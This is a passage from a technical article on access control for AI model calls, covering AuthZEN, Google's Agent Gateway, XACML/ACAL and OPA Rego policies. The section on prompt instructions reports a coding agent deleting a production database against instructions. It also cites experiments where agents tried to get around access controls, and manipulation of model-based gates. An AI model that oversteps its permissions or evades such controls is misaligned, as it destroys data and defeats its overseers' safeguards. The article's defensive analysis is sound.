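                    "properties": { "region": "EU" } } },
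    { "resource": { "type": "model", "id": "general-us",
                    "properties": { "region": "US" } } },
    { "resource": { "type": "model", "id": "small-eu",
                    "properties": { "region": "EU" } } }
  ]
}
```

The decision point returns the answers in the same order:

```json
{
  "evaluations": [
    { "decision": true },
    { "decision": false, "context": { "reason": "R2" } },
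    { "decision": true }
  ]
}
```

If the EU servers are overloaded, the gateway can skip the US copy and use the small model. It should use these answers only for an immediate retry, since the lawyer's clearance could change later.

By default, the decision point evaluates every question. The gateway can also have it stop at the first denial or the first permit. Stopping at the first permit suits a gateway that lists models in order of preference and needs only one that the lawyer may use.

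Decision points can optionally support searches, which return a list instead of a yes or no. The chat tool could request all the models a person may use and show only those in its menu, though the gateway still has to check each call. An auditor could search for subjects to find out who can use the security model. The standard defines the format of the search request but doesn't make the result any easier to compute.

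In the web version, developers can easily mistake a refusal for an approval because it arrives with HTTP status code 200, which normally signals success. Here, the code means only that the decision point processed the request successfully. Code 401 means that the enforcement point failed to prove its identity to the decision point. If the gateway checks only for code 200 and ignores the `decision` field, it will forward every call that the rules deny.

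### What the standard leaves open

Gazitt and colleagues require a secure connection between the decision point and the enforcement point. They also recommend that the decision point authenticate the enforcement point, since an outsider could otherwise learn the rules by sending many test requests. They leave the authentication method to the organisation and don't specify a rule language or the internal design of a decision point.

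The standard doesn't set a vocabulary for describing models in the `properties` fields. If the gateway sends "confidential" and the rules use "level-3", both follow the standard, but the values don't match. The standard also doesn't define what an obligation means. XACML requires an enforcement point to refuse access if it can't interpret an obligation, but this standard only permits it to refuse, so a company that depends on logging has to make the refusal mandatory in its own gateway.

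The standard also assumes that the decision point trusts the enforcement point. If the gateway reports that a US model is in the EU, the decision point will permit the lawyer's call. Looking up the region in the company's own catalogue prevents this mistake, but it doesn't help if the gateway names one model and calls another, or ignores the decision. Gazitt and colleagues accept this dependence because the enforcement point is ultimately responsible for carrying out the decision.

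### A deployed case: Google's Agent Gateway

Google Cloud's Agent Gateway can hand its decisions to an outside engine. The *Agent Gateway overview* describes two kinds of traffic that the gateway handles: from clients to agents on Google's cloud, and from those agents to tools, models and services anywhere. By default, the gateway blocks outbound traffic to destinations that administrators haven't registered and authorized, although they can choose to allow unregistered ones.

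The gateway can apply some rules itself. It can restrict an agent to certain tools if the agent uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It doesn't extract attributes from the bodies of other requests, so a rule that depends on a field in an ordinary model call needs another component. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* sets out how to add one:

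1. An administrator registers the engine's address as an authorization extension.
2. The administrator attaches the extension to the gateway through a policy, and chooses whether the policy works from request headers alone or from the full content of requests and responses.
3. When a matching call arrives, the gateway contacts the engine, which can inspect, change or block it.

The engine can be Google's permission service, its content filter Model Armor, or a service the customer runs. Google Cloud recommends combining a header check with a content check, which keeps authorization separate from filtering. Other companies also supply engines. For example, Google Cloud describes a partnership with Broadcom to scan model requests and tool calls for confidential data.

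The example company could put the prompt's label in a header and have its own engine apply R1 and R2 without receiving the contract's text. A custom engine that checks content has to use ext_proc, a protocol from the open-source proxy Envoy, instead of the AuthZEN format. A company whose decision point accepts only AuthZEN requests would need a small service to translate between the two, similar to XACML's context handler.

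The link to a custom engine also needs protection. The gateway encrypts the connection but doesn't validate the engine's certificate, so it can't confirm that it has reached the right server. An attacker who could redirect the connection might permit every call. Google Cloud therefore tells customers to keep the engine inside their private network.

The product has similar gaps in coverage. It handles outbound requests only "from agents configured to use the gateway", according to Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to VPC network*. Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway* lists further exceptions. Customers can't attach the gateway to agents created before 29 April 2026 on Agent Runtime, Google's service for running agents. For incoming calls to agents on that service, the gateway covers only the `query` and `streamQuery` methods, so its rules don't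 apply to `asyncQuery` calls.

Google Cloud offers an organisation-wide constraint that lets people create or update an agent only if it uses an approved gateway. This constraint applies only at creation and update, so an agent already running without a gateway can continue until someone updates it. Administrators should therefore also list existing agents.

### Instructions to a model are not enforcement

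Some developers put access rules in the model's system prompt, where they look much like any other instruction. The most basic problem with this, as in R2, is that the model applies the rules too late. If the US model is instructed to reject confidential documents from EU staff, it can do so only after the document has reached the US server and has therefore already been disclosed.

The problem is more general than R2. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) distinguishes hard enforcement, which is deterministic and can often provide guarantees, from soft enforcement, which depends on the uncertain output of a machine-learning model. It also distinguishes precise rules from vague ones, which helps match each rule to a suitable mechanism. A list of forbidden words is precise enough for ordinary software to enforce exactly, but a ban on hateful speech is vague, so a trained classifier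 is a reasonable choice.

Baracaldo objects to using soft enforcement for a rule that software could enforce exactly. She calls an instruction in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement because it amounts to a request. The model may fail to follow it by mistake or because someone has manipulated the model. She accepts such instructions as guidance to help an agent plan its work, as long as another component enforces the rule.

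Baracaldo's main example is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database after being clearly told not to make changes. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete data, whether it followed the instructions wouldn't have mattered. She also cites an experiment in which agents met harmless faults, such as a missing file. In 64.7% of the runs with these faults, the agents took dangerous actions, including attempts to get around access controls. That figure doesn't measure how often models disobey a specific instruction, and her paper is a survey and classification with no measurements of its own. But her argument doesn't depend on an exact failure rate, because if R3 can be enforced exactly, there is little reason to accept even occasional failures.

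Hard enforcement guarantees the correct result only for the values it receives, so a wrong label can still lead to a wrong decision.

Some norms can't be written as exact rules. Baracaldo's example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. No attribute records whether an answer is sycophantic, so she accepts soft enforcement as the best available option. The example company might similarly want people to use the general model only for work. It could use a classifier to flag likely personal use, but R1 to R4 don't need one because they can be checked by comparing recorded facts.

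Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a product that uses a language model as a decision point. Administrators write constraints in plain English, and the model checks whether each tool call an agent proposes complies with them. By default, it also checks whether the call matches the user's request. A gateway then removes any call the model rejects. Google Cloud presents this as a supplement to ordinary access control.

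In an example from Google Cloud's *Best practices*, a constraint forbids an agent to start a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The user writes in the chat that a manager has approved the campaign and its $50,000 budget, and the engine allows the call because the conversation now documents an approval. Nothing in the example checks with the manager. A rule that looks up the approval in a register would catch a user who invented it.

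Google Cloud also advises administrators to use exact limits, such as a maximum of 72 hours for a server, because language models handle them better than words like "reasonable". But an ordinary rule can check a numerical limit without error. The language model is more useful for judging whether a proposed action fits the user's request, which is hard to express as a comparison of attributes.

### Letting a language model take the decision

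*LLMAC* (Zisad and Hasan, 2026) proposes giving the whole access decision to a language model. They argue that conventional schemes are poorly suited to conditions that change as work proceeds, and that a model can learn such conditions from examples and explain its decisions in plain language.

Zisad and Hasan's test uses seven rules for a system in which students submit and review homework. For instance, an author may replace a piece of homework until it has been submitted, and nobody may grade it before it has at least two reviews. A program generated 10,000 artificial requests, each with the state of the homework, the correct decision and a short explanation. They trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, on 10% of the data and compared it with their own versions of three conventional schemes.

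| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLMAC | 98.5% |
| Attribute-based control | 58.5% |
| Discretionary control | 27.5% |
| Role-based control | 14.5% |

The comparison doesn't show that attribute rules are worse at this task. A complete set of them would score 100%, because the conventional program that generated the data computed the correct answers to all 10,000 requests by applying the seven rules. The attribute-based version scored 0% on grading, evidently because it didn't implement the "at least two reviews" rule, which is a simple comparison between an attribute and a number.

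The high score may also say little about what the model learned. The paper doesn't state the size or composition of the test set, but its figures fit a set of 200 requests, made up as follows:

- 26 requests to upload homework, all legitimate;
- 38 requests to replace homework, of which three are legitimate;
- 136 requests for the other five actions, none legitimate.

On such a set, a program that allows every upload and refuses everything else would get 197 answers right, or 98.5%. It would also match LLMAC's published accuracy for all seven actions and its three other overall scores (99.1% precision, 94.8% recall and 96.8% macro-F1). The set is reconstructed from the published percentages, and other sets might fit them too. But if the reconstruction is correct, the test can't show whether the model would ever allow a legitimate review or grade.

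The explanations are also less informative than they look. One sample refusal gives the reason "Homework already submitted or user not the author", so the user has to work out which of the two applies. An ordinary decision point could return the same sentence whenever that rule denies a request.

In access control, it matters whether an error wrongly permits a request or wrongly refuses one. In the reconstructed test, LLMAC's three errors are all refusals of legitimate requests, and it correctly refuses all 171 forbidden ones. This is encouraging, but with a sample of 171, the true rate of wrongful permits could still be as high as about 1.7%, at 95% confidence.

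Even a lower rate is a problem when callers can try again. If the gate wrongly permits a fraction *e* of forbidden requests, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* at 1%, a caller has an even chance of success after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after about 300. A script can make that many attempts in minutes. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model set to give repeatable answers will keep refusing a request it has refused once. But a caller can vary the request, and someone who learns from each refusal may need fewer attempts than the formula predicts. Baracaldo also reports that researchers have manipulated several model-based gates into allowing forbidden actions. Zisad and Hasan leave tests of such attacks to future work.

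Errors would be frequent even without bad intent. If each of the company's 600 employees made ten calls a day, an error rate of 1.5% would mean 90 wrong decisions daily. A written rule can also be wrong, but it is wrong in the same way each time, so somebody can find the mistake by running the 864 cases and correct it.

If the company still wants a language model to judge calls, for example to detect personal use, it can run that check after the decision point has permitted a call and use it only to refuse. A mistake by the language model could then block legitimate work, but it couldn't grant access that R1 to R4 deny.

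## Writing the rules in XACML

Before the company can run its 864 cases, someone has to write R1 to R3 in a form that a decision point can evaluate. XACML provides a language for this and exact procedures for settling conflicts between rules. Its draft successor, ACAL, keeps the main ideas of XACML 3.0 (2013) and simplifies several of them. ACAL has no syntax of its own, and JACAL is the format for writing it in JSON.

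### Rules, policies and targets

A **rule** has an effect, either Permit or Deny, and can have a condition, which is a true-or-false expression about attributes. A rule without a condition applies to every request that reaches it.

The PDP bases its decision on a **policy** rather than a single rule. A policy contains rules, other policies or both, and specifies the combining algorithm that turns their results into one. It can also have a **target**, an expression that limits it to certain requests. If the company puts R3 in a policy with the target "the model is the security model", the PDP can skip that policy for the other three models.

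XACML 3.0 has a more complicated structure, in which rules go into policies and policies go into a separate container called a policy set. Rules, like policies, can have targets, but a target can only compare attributes with fixed values. R2 compares the caller's region with the model's region, so in version 3.0 that comparison has to be a condition. ACAL merges policies and policy sets, removes targets from rules, and lets a policy's target be any true-or-false expression.

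Because policies can refer to each other, the legal department could maintain R2 in one policy and the security department R3 in another. Both departments then have to be careful with identifiers when they revise their policies. Legg and Dangerville warn that revising a policy under the same identifier may affect other policies that refer to it, and that if the identifier changes, those policies may continue to use the old text.

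### Attributes with several values

Directories often store more than one value for an attribute, so the PDP puts the values into a **bag**. A bag has no order, can contain duplicates and holds values of only one type. Whoever writes a rule has to decide how the rule should handle several values.

Suppose the directory lists an employee under both finance and security. R3 should let her use the security model if her identity check is current. The function `string-is-in` is the right test because it checks whether the bag contains "security". A rule that checked for any department other than security would deny her access because the bag also contains "finance". The function `string-one-and-only` returns the value from a bag that contains exactly one value and fails otherwise. It suits an attribute like region, where two values probably mean that the directory is wrong.

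Legg and Dangerville use the word "attribute" in place of "group" and "role", so a role needs no special syntax. In JACAL, this part of a request describes a caller with two roles:

```json
{
  "Category": "access-subject",
  "RequestAttribute": [
    {
      "AttributeId": "role",
      "Value": ["security-analyst", "policy-reviewer"]
    }
  ]
}
```

A rule for security analysts checks whether the bag of the caller's roles contains the security analyst role. If several roles should have access, the rule checks whether the caller's roles and the accepted roles share at least one value. In the ACAL draft's example, the organisation defines its own `role` attribute, so two organisations may use different identifiers for it.

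### R1 to R3 in ALFA

Few people would want to write XACML's XML by hand. The Abbreviated Language for Authorization (ALFA) is a shorter notation that a compiler translates into XACML 3.0. The three rules look like this, without the declarations that link names such as `user.region` to XACML attributes:

```
policy modelCalls {
  apply denyOverrides

  rule R1 {
    permit
    condition integerOneAndOnly(user.clearance)
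              >= integerOneAndOnly(prompt.label)
  }

  rule R2 {
    deny
    condition integerOneAndOnly(prompt.label) == 3
      && not(stringOneAndOnly(user.region)
             == stringOneAndOnly(model.region))
  }

  rule R3 {
    deny
    condition stringOneAndOnly(model.id) == "security-us"
      && (not(stringIsIn("security", user.department))
          || not(booleanOneAndOnly(user.checkCurrent)))
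  }
}
```

The company stores clearances and labels as numbers: 1 for public, 2 for internal and 3 for confidential. If it stored them as words, R1 would compare them alphabetically and rank "confidential" lowest and "public" highest, so someone with public clearance could send confidential prompts. A test of all the cases would reveal the mistake, because the rules would permit 333 cases instead of 407.

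XACML functions accept only certain types of data, so software can find some errors before anyone uses the policy, such as a comparison between a numerical clearance and a label stored as text. It can't detect a valid number entered by mistake, such as 2 instead of 3.

R2 tests for 3 alone, so if the company adds a fourth level, "secret", with the number 4, R2 won't stop secret prompts from leaving the caller's region. Writing `>= 3` in R2 would cover any higher label added later. Legg and Dangerville describe a similar problem with exceptions in rules. In their example, everyone in an engineering department except secretaries may change the source code. When the department merges with another that calls the same job "administrative assistant", those employees gain access by accident.

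Another system has to change the `checkCurrent` attribute when a check expires. XACML can instead calculate whether the check is still current. It has standard attributes for the time of authentication and the current time, and functions for adding a duration to a date. If a login counts as the identity check and lasts for 24 hours, R3 can add 24 hours to the login time and compare the result with the current time.

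### The four results

A rule returns its effect if its condition is true and **NotApplicable** if the condition is false. If the PDP can't evaluate the condition, for instance because an attribute source is down, the rule returns **Indeterminate**.

Some combining algorithms also keep track of what a failed rule or policy could have returned:

- Indeterminate{P} means that it could have returned Permit but not Deny.
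- Indeterminate{D} means that it could have returned Deny but not Permit.
- Indeterminate{DP} means that it could have returned either.

The PDP uses these distinctions only while it combines results. The enforcement point receives a plain Indeterminate.

**Deny-overrides** gives a denial priority over a permit. The PDP works down this list and stops at the first line that fits:

1. If any result is Deny, the policy returns Deny.
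2. If any result is Indeterminate{DP}, it returns Indeterminate{DP}.
3. If there is an Indeterminate{D} together with a Permit or an Indeterminate{P}, it returns Indeterminate{DP}.
4. If there is an Indeterminate{D}, it returns Indeterminate{D}.
5. If any result is Permit, it returns Permit.
6. If there is an Indeterminate{P}, it returns Indeterminate{P}.
7. Otherwise, it returns NotApplicable.

Suppose R1 permits a confidential prompt but the PDP can't evaluate R2 because the catalogue of models is offline. R2 might have denied the call, so line 3 returns an error instead of a permit. An error in a second permit rule wouldn't change the result, since R1 permits the call and line 5 comes before line 6.

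**Permit-overrides** is the mirror image. Its definition is the same list with Permit and Deny exchanged, and P and D exchanged.

**First-applicable** evaluates the rules in the order they are written and returns the first result other than NotApplicable, even if that result is an error. If every rule is NotApplicable, so is the policy.

**Deny-unless-permit** returns Permit if at least one result is Permit and Deny otherwise, so it never returns NotApplicable or Indeterminate. Its counterpart, **permit-unless-deny**, returns Deny if at least one result is Deny and Permit otherwise.

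### One conflict and 864 cases

A security analyst in the EU has confidential clearance and a current identity check. She sends a confidential prompt to the security model, which runs in the US. The PDP evaluates the rules as follows:

- R1 compares 3 with 3 and returns Permit.
- R2 finds a confidential label and two different regions, and returns Deny.
- R3 finds that she works in security and has a current check. Its condition is false, so it returns NotApplicable.

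Deny-overrides refuses the call. Permit-overrides and deny-unless-permit allow it because R1 returned Permit. Under first-applicable, the result depends on whether R1 or R2 comes first.

Running all the cases shows how much depends on this choice. The counts assume that no errors occur.

| How the company combines R1 to R3 | Permit | Deny | NotApplicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | 407 | 309 | 148 |
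| Permit-overrides | 576 | 140 | 148 |
| First-applicable, with R1 first | 576 | 140 | 148 |
| First-applicable, with R1 last | 407 | 309 | 148 |
| Deny-unless-permit | 576 | 288 | 0 |
| Permit-unless-deny | 555 | 309 | 0 |

Changing `denyOverrides` to `permitOverrides` permits 169 cases that would otherwise be denied. In 36 of them, a confidential prompt goes to one of the three ordinary models in the wrong region. The other 133 involve the security model. In 132 of these, the caller works in another department or has no current check, and in the last, the caller is the EU analyst.

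Permit-overrides makes R2 and R3 useless. They can now deny a call only when R1 hasn't permitted it, and the company intends to refuse all those calls anyway. A reviewer who reads only the three rules would see nothing wrong, because their text hasn't changed.

### Refusing the 148 cases

The company wants to refuse the 148 cases where no rule applies. Legg and Dangerville strongly recommend turning such results into denials in the policy itself, so the outcome doesn't depend on how an enforcement point interprets NotApplicable.

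Deny-unless-permit never returns NotApplicable. If the company applies it directly to R1, R2 and R3, it refuses the 148 cases, but it also permits the 169 cases that R2 and R3 should block.

Adding a fourth rule that denies everything doesn't work either. Under deny-overrides, that rule would override R1, so the company would refuse all 864 cases.

The solution is to use two levels. The inner policy combines the three rules with deny-overrides, as before, and an outer one applies deny-unless-permit to the result:

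```
policyset allCalls {
  apply denyUnlessPermit
  modelCalls
}
```

The outer level receives one result for each request. It keeps the 407 permits and 309 denials and turns the 148 NotApplicable results into denials, which brings the total denials to 457. It also denies any request for which the inner policy returns Indeterminate.

The result depends on the level at which each combining algorithm is used. Suppose the legal department keeps R2 in its own policy and chooses deny-unless-permit for it because that seems cautious. R2 can't return Permit, so the policy denies every request. If the company then combines the departments' policies with deny-overrides, nobody can use any model. The ACAL draft describes deny-unless-permit as particularly useful at the top level, and in this example it should be used only at that level.

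First-applicable can produce the same 407 permits with a single level if the company lists R2, R3, R1 and then a rule that denies everything. This is easy to read but fragile. A rule added after the final deny never takes effect, and moving R1 to the top permits the 169 cases again.

### Obligations and advice

A decision can include **obligations**, which the enforcement point must carry out, and **advice**, which it may ignore. For example, when R2 denies a call to the US copy of the general model, the decision could include advice to use the EU copy.

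Suppose the company lets staff send internal prompts to outside providers only if the gateway first removes customers' names. The company attaches this duty to the permit as an obligation, so a gateway that has no redaction software, or doesn't recognise the instruction, must not forward the prompt. If the duty were advice, the same gateway could send the names to the provider and still comply with the standard.

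ACAL lets an obligation have its own condition, so this one can apply only to internal prompts. Obligations in XACML 3.0 have no conditions, so the company would need a separate permit rule for internal prompts.

The PDP doesn't return every obligation in a policy. It passes one upward only if the result of the rule or policy that contains it matches the result at the next level. This affects logging in several ways:

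- If R1 has an obligation to log permitted calls, the EU analyst's refused call leaves no entry. R1 returned Permit, but the policy returned Deny.
- If the company attaches logging for both outcomes to the inner policy, the log misses the 148 cases where that policy returns NotApplicable.
- If it attaches logging for both outcomes to the outer policy, the obligation accompanies all 864 decisions.

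An important duty shouldn't depend on which rule the PDP happens to evaluate. Under permit-overrides, the PDP can stop as soon as one rule returns Permit, so it may never reach another permit rule that requires redaction. Deny-overrides has the same problem with denials. In 33 of the 864 cases, EU staff who may not use the security model try to send it a confidential prompt, and both R2 and R3 deny the request. If each rule has its own advice for the user, the PDP may return either message. The ordered version of deny-overrides evaluates rules in their written order, which makes the message predictable.

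An obligation can also block a call that the rules permit. Suppose the log entry has to include the caller's cost centre. If the PDP can't obtain that value and treats this as an error, the rule or policy that contains the obligation becomes Indeterminate. Under the nested policy, the call would then be refused, even though R1 to R3 don't use the cost centre. Log entries should therefore require only attributes that are always available.

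### From version 3.0 to the 2026 drafts

OASIS replaced XACML 2.0, which dated from February 2005, with version 3.0 in 2013. It published a corrected text, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), four years later. The next version took until 18 February 2026, when OASIS published first committee drafts of three main documents:

- ACAL contains the concepts, the functions and the combining algorithms.
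- OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) specifies how to write them in XML. The name XACML, which used to cover the whole standard, now covers only this format.
- OASIS's *JSON Representation of ACAL Version 1.0 (JACAL)* (2026) does the same for JSON.

Besides merging policies with policy sets, ACAL has a single list of combining algorithms, while XACML 3.0 had separate lists for rules and policies. Obligations and advice share one format, with a field that distinguishes them. Policy authors can also define short names, such as `deny-overrides` for `urn:oasis:names:tc:acal:1.0:combining-algorithm:deny-overrides`.

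ACAL reverses the order of the arguments in 14 functions, including the one that tests how a piece of text begins, which could cause serious errors when companies convert old policies. Suppose an old rule denies contractors any model whose name starts with "general-". If a conversion tool updates the function's name but not the order of its arguments, then for a model named "general-us" the new rule tests whether "general-" starts with "general-us". That is false, so the rule no longer denies access, and no error message appears. Running the same cases through the old and new policies would catch this.

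The drafts aren't finished. One section of ACAL still contains the editors' note that it "needs a major rewrite to de-emphasize XML". According to OASIS's *Minutes for 17 February 2026 TC Meeting* (2026), the committee voted to submit JACAL, XACML 4.0 and a related document to a 30-day public review. As of October 2026, the latest public step appears to be the publication of the drafts a day after that vote. A committee draft has to pass further votes before it can become an OASIS Standard, so XACML 3.0 is still the safer choice for a system that has to work now.

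### Is XACML too verbose, and does anyone still choose it?

Critics of XACML commonly complain that its policies are too long and that few new systems use it. The first complaint is easy to check. R2 takes six lines in ALFA, and this is the same rule in JACAL:

```json
{
  "Rule": {
    "Id": "R2",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Condition": { "Apply": {
      "FunctionId": "and",
      "Expression": [
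        { "Apply": {
          "FunctionId": "integer-equal",
          "Expression": [
            { "Apply": {
              "FunctionId": "integer-one-and-only",
              "Expression": [{ "AttributeDesignator": {
                "Category": "action",
                "AttributeId": "label",
                "DataType": "integer" } }] } },
            { "Value": 3 }] } },
        { "Apply": {
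          "FunctionId": "not",
          "Expression": [{ "Apply": {
            "FunctionId": "string-equal",
            "Expression": [
              { "Apply": {
                "FunctionId": "string-one-and-only",
                "Expression": [{ "AttributeDesignator": {
                  "Category": "access-subject",
                  "AttributeId": "user-region" } }] } },
              { "Apply": {
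                "FunctionId": "string-one-and-only",
                "Expression": [{ "AttributeDesignator": {
                  "Category": "resource",
                  "AttributeId": "model-region" } }] } }] } }] } }] } }
  }
}
```

JACAL improves on XACML 3.0, where every function, category and data type needs its full identifier, and every attribute reference must state a data type and whether the attribute must be present. But changing from XML to JSON removes only some of the length, because much of it comes from writing each comparison as a nested function call, which JACAL still requires. ALFA deals with this better because people can write and review a short version, and the compiler generates the long one.

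JSON has a clearer advantage for checking the structure of policies. In the XACML 4.0 draft, OASIS notes that an older version of the XML schema language can't express some of ACAL's constraints, and that few tools support the newer version that can. Developers may therefore need a second language, alongside the schema, to check those constraints. The JACAL draft expresses similar constraints in an ordinary JSON schema.

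There are no good figures on how many new systems use XACML, though there are some signs of declining interest. The committee had three voting members at its February meeting, and the public tests OASIS lists of whether XACML products work together all date from 2007 to 2013. But a small committee can maintain a widely used standard, and companies don't usually publish their access rules.

Defenders of XACML reply that its architecture and its way of making decisions have outlived the XML. They are right about the architecture, since the AuthZEN standard by Gazitt and colleagues keeps the division into decision and enforcement points. The AuthZEN group's *Meeting Notes 2026-01-29* (2026) also list an XACML 3.0 profile as an agenda item, though that does not mean the profile was finished. The way of making decisions has survived less well, because AuthZEN keeps neither the four results nor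 the strict treatment of obligations.

The example company has only three rules, so XACML would offer it little that a simpler language couldn't. XACML becomes more useful when several departments write policies separately and need an agreed way to resolve conflicts, or when a gateway must perform duties such as redaction before it forwards a prompt.

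## Writing the rules for Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent (OPA) suits a company that wants central rules without the complexity of XACML. OPA's *Introduction* describes it as a general-purpose policy engine that other software can hand decisions to. It works as a decision point, but it has no built-in concept of a user, a role or a permit. It takes and returns JSON, and the rules determine what the values mean.

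The gateway sends OPA an `input` document with the facts about one call. OPA has already loaded other information, such as the catalogue of models, as `data`. The rules compute an answer from both. The answer can be true or false, a number, a list or an object.

OPA doesn't log people in, intercept calls or carry out its own decisions. It leaves all of that to the gateway.

### How Rego works

OPA's language, Rego, descends from Datalog, a query language in which an author states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows from them. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, Rego extends Datalog to nested documents such as JSON. This rule defines who may use the security model:

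```rego
security_access if {
  input.user.department == "security"
  input.user.check_current
}
```

The rule is true if both lines hold. Lines within a rule work as "and", and several rules with the same name work as "or". If the company wants to admit its head of security, who belongs to another department, it can add a second rule:

```rego
security_access if input.user.id == "head@example.com"
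```

Each rule applies independently, so the second rule also exempts her from the identity check. If she should need a current check, that rule has to include the identity check line too.

For an employee in marketing, neither rule is true, so `security_access` is undefined, meaning it has no value. Any comparison with an undefined value is also undefined, even one that uses `!=`. The keyword `not` turns an undefined or false result into true, and a line such as `default allow := false` supplies a value when no rule does.

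An undefined value can stop a deny rule from taking effect. An author might write R2 with the comparison `input.user.region != data.catalogue[input.model].region`. If somebody forgets to enter a new model in the catalogue, the comparison is undefined and R2 doesn't deny the call. It is safer to define `same_region` as a separate rule and deny the call if `not same_region`, because this also denies calls to models without a recorded region.

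Until recently, even `not` could fail in this way. According to the Open Policy Agent release notes of May 2026, OPA calculated the inner parts of expressions such as `not f(g(input.x))` first, and abandoned the whole rule if one of them was undefined. If R3 had calculated from a timestamp whether someone's check was recent, a missing timestamp would have cancelled the denial. A new import, `future.keywords.not`, makes the `not` succeed in such cases, and the project recommends it for every policy that uses `not`.

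Rules about lists have a different trap. Suppose a prompt comes with several files, each with its own label, and the caller needs clearance for all of them:

```rego
files_cleared if {
  every file in input.files {
    input.user.clearance >= file.label
  }
}
```

If the rule uses `some file in input.files` instead of `every`, with the comparison on the next line, one public file is enough to make it true, because Rego needs only one value that satisfies both lines. An `every` statement is true for an empty list, so a prompt without files passes, and so does a prompt whose files the gateway failed to list.

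### R1 to R3 in Rego

The policy below uses the syntax of OPA 1.0 and later. Clearances and labels are numbers, as in the ALFA version, where 3 means confidential.

```rego
package modelcalls

import future.keywords.not

default allow := false

allow if {
  count(permit) > 0
  count(deny) == 0
}

permit contains "R1" if input.user.clearance >= input.label

deny contains "R2" if {
  input.label == 3
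  not same_region
}

deny contains "R3" if {
  input.model == "security-us"
  not security_access
}

same_region if {
  input.user.region == data.catalogue[input.model].region
}

security_access if {
  input.user.department == "security"
  input.user.check_current
}

decision := {"allow": allow, "denied_by": deny}
```

The keyword `contains` builds a set. Here `permit` collects the names of the rules that permit a call, and `deny` collects the names of those that deny it. If no rule adds anything, the set is empty, not undefined, so the policy can still count its members.

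When the finance analyst in the EU sends her confidential results to the general model on US servers, the gateway sends OPA this input and requests the value of `decision`:

```json
{
  "input": {
    "user": {
      "id": "analyst@example.com",
      "department": "finance",
      "region": "EU",
      "clearance": 3,
      "check_current": true
    },
    "model": "general-us",
    "label": 3
  }
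}
```

OPA works out the answer as follows:

1. Her clearance of 3 is at least the label of 3, so `permit` contains R1.
2. The label is 3. The catalogue gives the model's region as US and hers is EU, so `same_region` is undefined, `not same_region` is true, and `deny` contains R2.
3. The model is not `security-us`, so R3 adds nothing.
4. The rule for `allow` needs an empty `deny` set. There is one member, so the rule fails and the default of `false` applies.

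The gateway receives:

```json
{ "result": { "allow": false, "denied_by": ["R2"] } }
```

The steps follow the order of the text for readability, but OPA may evaluate them in another order without changing the result. If the analyst selects `general-eu`, then `same_region` is `true`, `deny` is empty, and `allow` is `true`.

Because an answer can be any JSON value, the same policy can also list the models that a caller may use for a particular prompt:

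```rego
usable contains model if {
  some model, _ in data.catalogue
  allow with input.model as model
}
```

The keyword `with` replaces part of the input during one evaluation, so OPA can use it to test each model in the catalogue in turn. For the analyst's prompt, OPA returns `general-eu` and `small-eu`. This list could replace an AuthZEN search.

### Forgetting that a denial should win

In XACML, an author can select deny-overrides by name. Rego has no combining algorithms, so the author has to write that logic, as in the two lines inside `allow` above. `permit` and `deny` are ordinary names the author chose, so denials affect `allow` only if it refers to `deny`.

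Open Policy Agent's *Access Control Systems* compares Rego with Amazon's cloud access system, which always refuses a request that one statement allows and another denies. An administrator used to this may assume that OPA does the same.

The table shows what happens to the 864 cases when the author makes some likely mistakes.

| How the author writes `allow` | True | False | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
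| True if a rule permits and none denies | 407 | 457 | 0 |
| True if R1 permits, with no mention of `deny` | 576 | 288 | 0 |
| True if no rule denies, with no mention of `permit` | 555 | 309 | 0 |
| R1 sets it to true; R2 and R3 set it to false | 407 | 288 | 169 |

The second row gives the same result as permit-overrides in XACML, and the mistake is again invisible in the text of R2 and R3.

The last row is the most natural translation of "R1 permits, R2 denies", but OPA reports an error when rules give one name two different values. This happens in the 169 cases where R1 permits a call that R2 or R3 denies. The error is useful during testing because it reveals the conflict. In production, a gateway that lets calls through when OPA returns an error would forward all 169 calls.

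### The same decisions from a role table

Rego can also look up permissions in a table of roles. The company's eight roles fit in a short one, because a role that may send a model confidential prompts may also send it less sensitive ones. The table therefore needs only the highest permitted label for each model:

```rego
package modelroles

ceiling := {
  "A": {"general-eu": 1, "general-us": 1, "small-eu": 1},
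  "B": {"general-eu": 1, "general-us": 1, "small-eu": 1, "security-us": 1},
  "C": {"general-eu": 2, "general-us": 2, "small-eu": 2},
  "D": {"general-eu": 2, "general-us": 2, "small-eu": 2, "security-us": 2},
  "E": {"general-eu": 3, "general-us": 2, "small-eu": 3},
  "F": {"general-eu": 3, "general-us": 2, "small-eu": 3, "security-us": 2},
  "G": {"general-eu": 2, "general-us": 3, "small-eu": 2},
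  "H": {"general-eu": 2, "general-us": 3, "small-eu": 2, "security-us": 3}
}

default allow := false

allow if {
  some role in data.user_roles[input.user.id]
  ceiling[role][input.model] >= input.label
}
```

The finance analyst holds role E, which allows labels up to 2 on the US general model, so OPA refuses her confidential prompt. Roles only grant permissions, so this package has no denials to combine. If administrators assign everyone the right role, it permits the same 407 cases as the other one.

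For a role-centric system, the company can require both packages to permit the call:

```rego
package combined

default allow := false

allow if {
  data.modelroles.allow
  data.modelcalls.allow
}
```

OPA helps less with assigning roles. The Open Policy Agent documentation says that OPA can't yet reject an assignment that breaks separation of duty, but it can list the people who already hold two conflicting roles. The sample rule finds only roles that someone holds directly, so a company with a role hierarchy would have to add the inherited ones.

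### Running OPA and supplying it with rules

OPA can run as a central server that answers requests from many enforcement points over the network. It can also run as a sidecar, a separate process on the same machine as the gateway, so requests don't have to cross the network. Programs written in Go can include OPA as a library, and programs in many other languages can run rules that OPA has compiled to WebAssembly, a portable format.

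Running the rules inside another program avoids communication between two processes, but the embedded version may support fewer functions. The Open Policy Agent (2025) blog announced a Swift version in May 2025 with just over 80 of OPA's built-in functions, and a policy that needs a missing function won't work there. For the example company, a sidecar next to the gateway is a sensible choice because it supports the full language and the company can update OPA without rebuilding the gateway.

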